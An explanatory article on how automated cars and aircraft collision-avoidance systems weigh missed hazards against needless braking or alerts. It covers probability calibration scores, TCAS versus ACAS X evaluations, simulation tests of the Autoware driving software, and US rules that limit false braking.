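For collision probabilities, the Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there wasn't. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. The table shows both scores for the 1,000 encounters with a true probability of 0.01.

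| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss | What the car does | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00996 | 0.064 | Drives on | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00990 | 0.056 | Brakes | 500 |
| 0.1 | 0.01800 | 0.127 | Brakes | 500 |

Both scores are best for the correct probability, but they are far worse for the tenfold exaggeration than for the fivefold understatement, which barely affects the Brier score. Yet only the understatement changes what the car does here, and it doubles the harm. A designer should therefore also add up the harm from the decisions that the estimates lead to.

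A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Across all 10,000 encounters, the average probability of a collision is 0.0019. If the model outputs 0.0019 every time, it predicts 19 collisions and 19 happen. But the car never brakes, so total harm is 1,900, the same as with no inflation. To do better, the model has to distinguish more dangerous encounters from less dangerous ones.

Serfling and colleagues calculated both scores for their simulated robot in the crowded corridor. The table gives the results for the densest scene, along with the Brier score of a planner that always predicts zero risk. That planner's score equals the share of time the robot spent in collision.

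| Pedestrian forecasts | Robot's own position | Brier score | Brier score if always zero | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated | Overconfident | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.13 |
| Inflated | Inflated | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.047 | 0.048 | 1.04 |
| Overconfident | Inflated | 0.053 | 0.053 | 1.16 |

With overconfident pedestrian forecasts, the computed risks were barely more informative than predicting zero every time. Log loss shows the problem more clearly, because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. A planner that predicted its average collision rate at every step would have a log loss of about 0.2. Only the robot with inflated forecasts and an overconfident position had a clearly lower loss.

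These scores cover only the next twentieth of a second, although the robot planned two seconds ahead. An estimate could be good over that short interval and still be poor far enough ahead for the robot to have time to react. A designer would need to score the forecasts at several time intervals, and to check the collision probabilities as well as the covariances used to compute them.

### Putting a price on braking

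Once the estimates are right, the penalty for braking doesn't have to be exact. In the example, the true penalty is 0.5, but the car makes the best choice in all 10,000 encounters if the designer sets it anywhere between 0.1 and 1. Without the correction, only a penalty between 0.1 and 0.2 would bring total harm down to 1,400.

The penalty for braking should also depend on who is behind the car. Suppose braking causes 0.01 units of harm on an empty road and 2 units when a motorcyclist is close behind. The car should then brake on the empty road if the collision probability is above 0.0001, but in front of the motorcyclist only if it is above 0.02. No single inflation factor can produce both decisions, so stopping needs its own penalty, as in the earlier waiting example.

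Designers have little evidence for choosing the right amount of caution, because NHTSA's published counts of hard braking don't separate needless stops from useful ones. People also disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an injury.

### Easing off before braking

A car usually has more choices than braking hard or driving on. Suppose it can ease off for a second and look again, which causes 0.05 units of harm. If the hazard turns out not to be real, the car speeds up again. If it is real, the car brakes, but 10% of the time it is too late. With a collision probability of *p*, the average harm from easing off is

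0.05 + *p* × (0.5 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.05 + 10.5*p*

Easing off does less harm than driving on if *p* is above about 0.0006, and less than braking at once if *p* is below about 0.043. The model's estimates of 0.001 and 0.002 are both in that range, so the car eases off in all 10,000 encounters. Total harm falls to about 700, half the total after correcting the estimates, even though the model's estimate is still wrong in 1,000 encounters. Inflating every estimate tenfold would make no difference, because the car would still ease off every time.

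The benefit of easing off depends on what the car learns from the second look. If the delay made braking too late 50% of the time instead of 10%, total harm would be about 1,455, slightly worse than correcting the estimates. Uber's software had more than five seconds to look at Elaine Herzberg and kept changing its classification of her. Easing off also can't help with a hazard that appears too late for a second look.

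### How aircraft avoid each other

Aircraft designers have faced the same choice between missed hazards and needless alarms for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb, descend or level off in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS projects both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will pass too close, it calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended after a five-second delay. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, and then the mildest instruction that gives enough.

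Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. But it gives many needless instructions in busy airspace. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US terminal areas came during normal operations. About half of all alerts involved aircraft passing each other at a normal vertical separation of 500 feet.

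A needless instruction from a collision avoidance system can make pilots trust the system less, disrupt other traffic or even cause a collision. Evaluators therefore count two kinds of near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. An "unresolved" near-collision happens both with and without the system, while an "induced" one happens only because the system intervened. The risk ratio is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

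| System | Unresolved | Induced | Total risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.90% | 1.62% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.67% | 0.81% | 1.48% |

TCAS itself caused nearly half of the near-collisions that remained, though its published parts add up to slightly less than the published total. For its successor, ACAS X, the share was more than half. A driving score that leaves out crashes from behind is like an aircraft evaluation that leaves out the near-collisions the system caused.

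### Charging for alerts

Kochenderfer (2010) proposed choosing TCAS's instructions by weighing a penalty for alerting against a penalty for colliding. ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, does this with a Markov decision process. In the version for airliners, the state consists of the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until they are too close horizontally. The model includes random changes in the other aircraft's movement and random delays in the pilot's response.

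A near-collision carries a large penalty, and giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a smaller one. A computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, calculates the expected penalty for each action in every state, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system averages the table's entries over the positions that are plausible given the sensor readings and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty.

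Katz and colleagues describe a case in which uncertainty about another aircraft's path leads the system to wait. If two aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, the other one might end up slightly above or below. An early instruction could send the pilot the wrong way, so it is better to wait until the direction is clear. Waiting is reasonable here only because there is still time to climb or descend.

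Holland and colleagues took 15 months and nine versions to tune the penalties. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds without resolving the conflict. The researchers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. But an infinite penalty is a hard rule, so the system can't reverse twice even when that would prevent a collision.

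The ninth version of ACAS X had a risk ratio 59% lower than TCAS's and gave 59% fewer alerts, although one passage in the paper gives the alert figure as 50%. It also gave 28% fewer of the most disruptive instructions. TCAS's extra alerts therefore didn't make it safer than ACAS X. Removing alerts from TCAS at random would not necessarily have made it safer, because ACAS X also had a better model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

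A later European evaluation found a smaller improvement in safety. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS with ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa gave about 60% fewer instructions, and its safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater when pilots followed them. But it was slightly less effective than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. It also gave an instruction in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In the other 15%, the aircraft were all closing very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety.

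These figures depend on how well the simulations represent real flights. Simulations that vary sensor errors and pilots' responses often produce more near-collisions, and the increase is larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Even so, the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, allows ACAS Xa as an alternative to the current version of TCAS (*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*), and so does the European Union (2025).

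### Testing with traffic that reacts

Aircraft evaluators could use nine months of US radar records to model how aircraft behave near each other. Evaluators of automated cars need a similar model of the surrounding traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for automated cars. It treats too much caution as a fault, partly because overcautious driving can cause rear-end crashes.

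Their Driving Intelligence Test puts the software into simulated traffic modelled on recorded human driving. Each simulated driver also has a small chance of not noticing a nearby vehicle for a while. This makes the traffic more realistic than recorded vehicles that never brake or simulated drivers who always react at once.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulation would take far too long. The test therefore uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous manoeuvres more common and then gives each resulting crash less weight:

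weight = probability in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test

If the test makes a driver 1,000 times as likely to cut in, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Aircraft evaluators use the same method. But someone has to guess which manoeuvres are dangerous. Liu and colleagues base the guess on how human drivers would cope with them, so software with unusual weaknesses might fail in situations that the test rarely produces.

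*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town, the system had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. It sometimes crashed because it kept going when it had the right of way, even though another driver was clearly not going to yield.

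The software also made needless stops in the test. At a green light, it stopped in the middle of the junction for a car on the crossing road. Its forecast didn't account for the red light facing that driver, so it predicted that the other car would keep going. Including the light in the forecast would probably have fixed this, but making the forecast more uncertain wouldn't have.

The other test, the Behavioral Competency Test, covers 14 driving skills. The software fails a skill if it has a single collision. Each run without a collision gets one of five grades, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. For example, if a car enters a pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian has left it, the gap is aggressive. A gap of 1.5 to 2 seconds is normal, and one of 5 seconds or more is ultra-conservative.

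Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. The table shows how it behaved as it approached the other road user in six situations. "Bold" combines the aggressive and assertive grades, "cautious" combines the conservative and ultra-conservative ones, and the remaining runs were normal.

| Situation | Collision | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 0% | 17% | 81% |
| Car ahead drifts into the lane | 0% | 66% | 34% |
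| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% | 1% | 38% |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| Car joins a roundabout | 46% | 54% | Under 1% |

The software was too cautious in some situations and far too bold in others. In 71% of runs at crosswalks, it also waited longer than normal after the pedestrian had gone. Inflating its uncertainty everywhere would probably have made it overreact even more to cars cutting in. The added uncertainty might not have helped pedestrians away from crosswalks if the software, like Uber's, wasn't designed to expect them there.

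The grades compare the software with typical driving and don't measure harm. Liu and colleagues took some limits from traffic studies and set others by engineering judgement. In the cut-in test, the other car keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, and there is nobody behind whom sudden braking could endanger. The crash-rate test includes other traffic, but Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so false or missed detections could not affect the result.

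The competency test was also tried on a real Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, with a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten runs, which is encouraging but compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

### A legal limit on false braking

Regulators can also test for needless braking directly. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks, known as FMVSS 127, includes two such tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadwork trenches, which can look like an obstacle on radar. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. In both tests, the car travels at 80 kilometres per hour and fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking by the driver.

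This limit allows only mild false braking. In the earlier two-car example, the driver behind could stop in time unless the leading car braked harder than about 4.3 metres per second squared.

The tests leave out most of the known causes of false braking, such as shadows on the road or a vehicle close ahead, which was the trigger in Hyundai's recall. A car that brakes for one steel plate in 20 would also probably pass a single run. The standard also requires cars to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. A manufacturer could meet those requirements with very sensitive software that gives false alarms outside the two tests.

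The standard originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main US trade group for carmakers challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

### Hazards too rare to calibrate

Calibration needs examples, and there are very few examples of the worst hazards. If something hasn't happened in *n* encounters, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a pedestrian steps out from behind fewer than one parked van in 10 million, a company would need records of about 30 million vans with no such case.

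A designer often needs to know much less than this. In the braking example, hard braking is worthwhile only if the collision probability is above 0.005, and about 600 encounters without a hazard are enough to show that it is lower. Showing that the car doesn't need to ease off either takes about 5,400. The company can collect these records without waiting for collisions, because a car that has passed a van can record whether anyone was behind it.

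Near misses are another source of data. Katz and colleagues report an estimate that fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions becomes an actual collision, so counting near-collisions gives evaluators at least ten times as many events. But near misses are a reliable measure of collision risk only if that proportion stays the same. For example, a car that learns to pass cyclists closely but precisely might have more near misses without more collisions.

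When the data run out, the designer has to judge how likely each possibility is. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new kind of hazard has a collision probability of 0.0001, and a 10% chance that the probability is 0.01. The weighted average is about 0.0011, so the car should ease off but not brake hard. Someone who thought the higher figure was 50% likely would make the same choice. Someone who gave it only a 1% chance would have the car drive on, and there may be no data to show who is right.

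No weighting helps with a possibility the designer has left out. The estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of 62 assumes that both crews follow its instructions. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew instead followed a conflicting instruction from an air traffic controller, and the two aircraft collided. EUROCONTROL later included pilots who ignore their instructions in its simulations. When one of the two pilots ignored them, the safety benefit of ACAS Xa was about 47% greater than that of TCAS, a much larger advantage than when both pilots complied.
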